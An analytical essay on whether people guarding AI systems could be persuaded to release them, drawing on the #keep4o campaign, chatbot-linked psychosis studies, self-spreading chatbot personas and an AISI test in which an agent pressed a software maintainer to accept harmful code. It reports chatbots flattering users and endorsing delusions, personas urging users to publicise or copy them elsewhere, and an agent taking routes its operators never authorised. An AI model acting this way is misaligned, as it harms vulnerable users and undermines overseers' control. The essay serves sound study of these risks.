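On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from the eight months to March 2026.

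OpenAI was the gatekeeper in this episode. It decided to withdraw GPT-4o, but its customers persuaded it to reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) explained in its retirement notice that some of them had wanted more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. There is no sign that GPT-4o asked anyone to campaign for it, though it may have made the campaign more likely by being pleasant to talk to.

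Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories. Among the 611 that fitted at least one, about two thirds expressed an emotional bond. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about users' rights.

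If a company withdrew a popular spreadsheet program, users would be just as likely to feel anger over a disrupted routine or a lost option, but less likely to feel grief. In these posts, some users wrote of losing a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, though, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their feelings.

Some observers regard the attachment itself as a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The warning holds even if the model has no wish to survive, because people grow fond of a model trained to please them, which makes it harder for the company to withdraw it, even for safety reasons.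 In 2000, Dan Fabulich worried about an AI whose arguments reached a wider public. Affection could put similar pressure on an AI's keeper without any argument.

That pressure kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI said that by the time it finally retired the model, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share was probably higher among people who could choose it, because most users don't pay for ChatGPT and so didn't have the option.

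### Delusions linked to chatbots

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. "AI psychosis" has become a common name for cases in which delusions appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, points out that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

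*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to a support group. About half came from the affected people and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme, that an AI was conscious, appeared in 47 reports. Many people had become isolated, some had lost jobs or relationships, and four reports described a death by suicide. Everyone who sent a report already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the reports can't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

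Chat logs are better evidence of what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that such conversations typically included encouragement of the user's grandeur, affectionate language and mistaken ideas about AI sentience. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. This case comes closer than most to a system arguing against something that protected the user, but Shah and Morrin attribute the mania to a substance he had taken.

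The best clinical record is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which searched for cases instead of waiting for people to report them. It covered the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. It found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had, according to the notes, made the psychosis worse. That is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. Clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer, so the true share could be considerably higher.

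The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off symptoms in only three previously healthy people. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. This supports prior vulnerability as the main explanation, though the categories have not been clinically validated. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that vulnerability and the chatbot's flattery work together, which seems more plausible than either alone.

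The timing suggests that the systems contributed to the harm. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered users too much. Users' vulnerability can't have changed that quickly. But the number of users was growing, and a survey that opened in August 2025 would attract people with recent troubles.

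The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* mentions a lawsuit in which an American family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son towards suicide. This is one side's account, and it is weak evidence until a court has tested it.

In most of these cases the chatbot agreed with the user, which would not help an AI party. Flattery pushes people further in the direction they are already going, so a system that endorsed whatever its user believed would also endorse a gatekeeper's reasons for refusing. The danger is greater for a gatekeeper who half wants to open the box, or who has begun to think that they alone understand the AI.

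### What OpenAI's estimates mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures count people who show signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. In any group of 800 million, some people will be psychotic or manic in a given week for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

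This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 0.01% of users are psychotic or manic, and the test detects 90% of them but also flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.009% + 0.06%, or about 0.07% of users, and only about one in eight of those flagged would be ill. The true number could also be higher than the estimate if the test misses many people who hide or never mention their symptoms.

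### Personas that users spread

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that led users to promote them. She searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found a recurring pattern that began mostly with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. A user announced that their AI had "awakened", then posted its manifestos, campaigned for AI rights or shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some users copied a description of their persona to another company's model, often at the persona's suggestion.

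Copying a persona is a weak form of release, because the user moves the character to a place where its original provider can't switch it off, but the model that produced the character stays where it was. Nobody in these accounts had decided beforehand not to do this.

Lopez's readers disagreed about who was persuading whom. One argued that the users were acting from misguided altruism, since people who think they have met a suffering mind will naturally try to help it. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of it, but thought the personas had also made users feel more important. Another reader compared the model to a curved mirror that enlarges ideas the user already has. Many users had started with a prompt designed to wake an AI, so they were already looking for an awakened AI. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is a pattern that arose without malice.

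Such a pattern could arise without any system trying to spread. Suppose chatbots produce a million odd characters, and one in a thousand asks its user for publicity. Users post about those thousand, other users copy the prompts, and the other 999,000 disappear with their chats. Anyone who then searches Reddit will conclude that odd characters usually ask for publicity. This selection goes beyond the press's preference for strange stories, because the copying also makes characters that ask for publicity more common.

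Lopez found that heavy cannabis use, psychedelic drugs, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were the strongest predictors of these cases, but she had no comparison group. The timing again suggests that the system played a part as well as the user, since cases multiplied in early April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o, and declined after OpenAI removed the model in August. Not every user ended up doing work for a persona. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of cases led to a project of some kind, and one user joked that people were serving as "copy and paste bots".

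A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had heard about the personas and set out to study them, then spent from April to late June in what they described as a trance. The commenter had slept too little, and another reader thought the symptoms were of an ordinary manic episode. If the account is accurate, knowing about the personas did not protect this person. However, they had approached the personas with curiosity rather than a resolve to refuse, and the curiosity may have made matters worse.

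### A maintainer who refused

During a test in July 2026, an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the agent internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure its full abilities, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

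The maintainer had something to protect, and the role included checking contributions before accepting them. But the agent was trying to get the code accepted because that might help it finish the test, and it did not ask for its own freedom. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagree about how to interpret the episode. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises the people who equip agents to hack and then tell them to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more worried that agents keep choosing routes their operators never authorised.

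The institute reviewed all of its test runs and published what it found, so press selection can't explain why this case is on record. But the refusal is one person's response to one agent, and the institute warns that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

### Rare cases among a billion users

If a billion people use chatbots, an event that happens to one user in a million will happen to a thousand people. That could be enough for newspapers to run several striking stories a week for years. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Among 800 million users, 2,000 cases would be one in 400,000, and 40,000 cases would be one in 20,000.

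Those fractions don't show that a typical gatekeeper would be safe, because most users never face a system that presses them for anything. The relevant figure is the share of pressed users who give way. If 10,000 out of a billion users give way, for example, that is one in 100,000 overall, but the share is higher among those a system pressed.

| Users whom a system presses | Share of all users who give way | Share of pressed users who give way |
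|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The number of news stories would be the same in each row, but a gatekeeper would have good reason to worry in the first row and very little reason in the last. Nobody has published how many users a system has pressed in this way.

A project also chooses its gatekeeper, and it could exclude people who seem vulnerable. The hospital record suggests that this would help only partly. Of the 28 patients whom Bergson and colleagues identified, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, so a rule against hiring anyone with a history of psychosis would have let them through. A rule against hiring anyone with a history of psychiatric medication would have excluded 25 of the 28, but it would also exclude many people who would make good gatekeepers.

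Lemoine and the LessWrong engineer both had technical training, and the engineer had studied the danger, so their cases are good evidence that expertise doesn't make everyone immune to a chatbot's appeal. They don't reliably show how often expertise fails to protect people. Lemoine was one person among hundreds at Google, but people discuss Google's staff because he believed LaMDA was alive, and choosing a company after such an event exaggerates the rate. Neither he nor the engineer had any training in refusing an AI's requests, so their cases provide almost no evidence about gatekeepers who have had it.

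An AI that talks to the public may need only one helper, but that helper must have the access needed to release something. Suppose that 10,000 of a billion users have such access, and that one person in a million is persuadable. If access and persuadability are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 is persuadable is about 1%. If people with access are a hundred times more persuadable than others, perhaps because they spend all day with the system and wonder what it is, the chance rises to 63%.

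AI companies could replace some of this guesswork with counts, because they can study their own chat logs. A company could take a random sample of conversations, find those in which its system asked a user to copy it, publicise it or keep it running, and count how many users said they had agreed and how many had refused.
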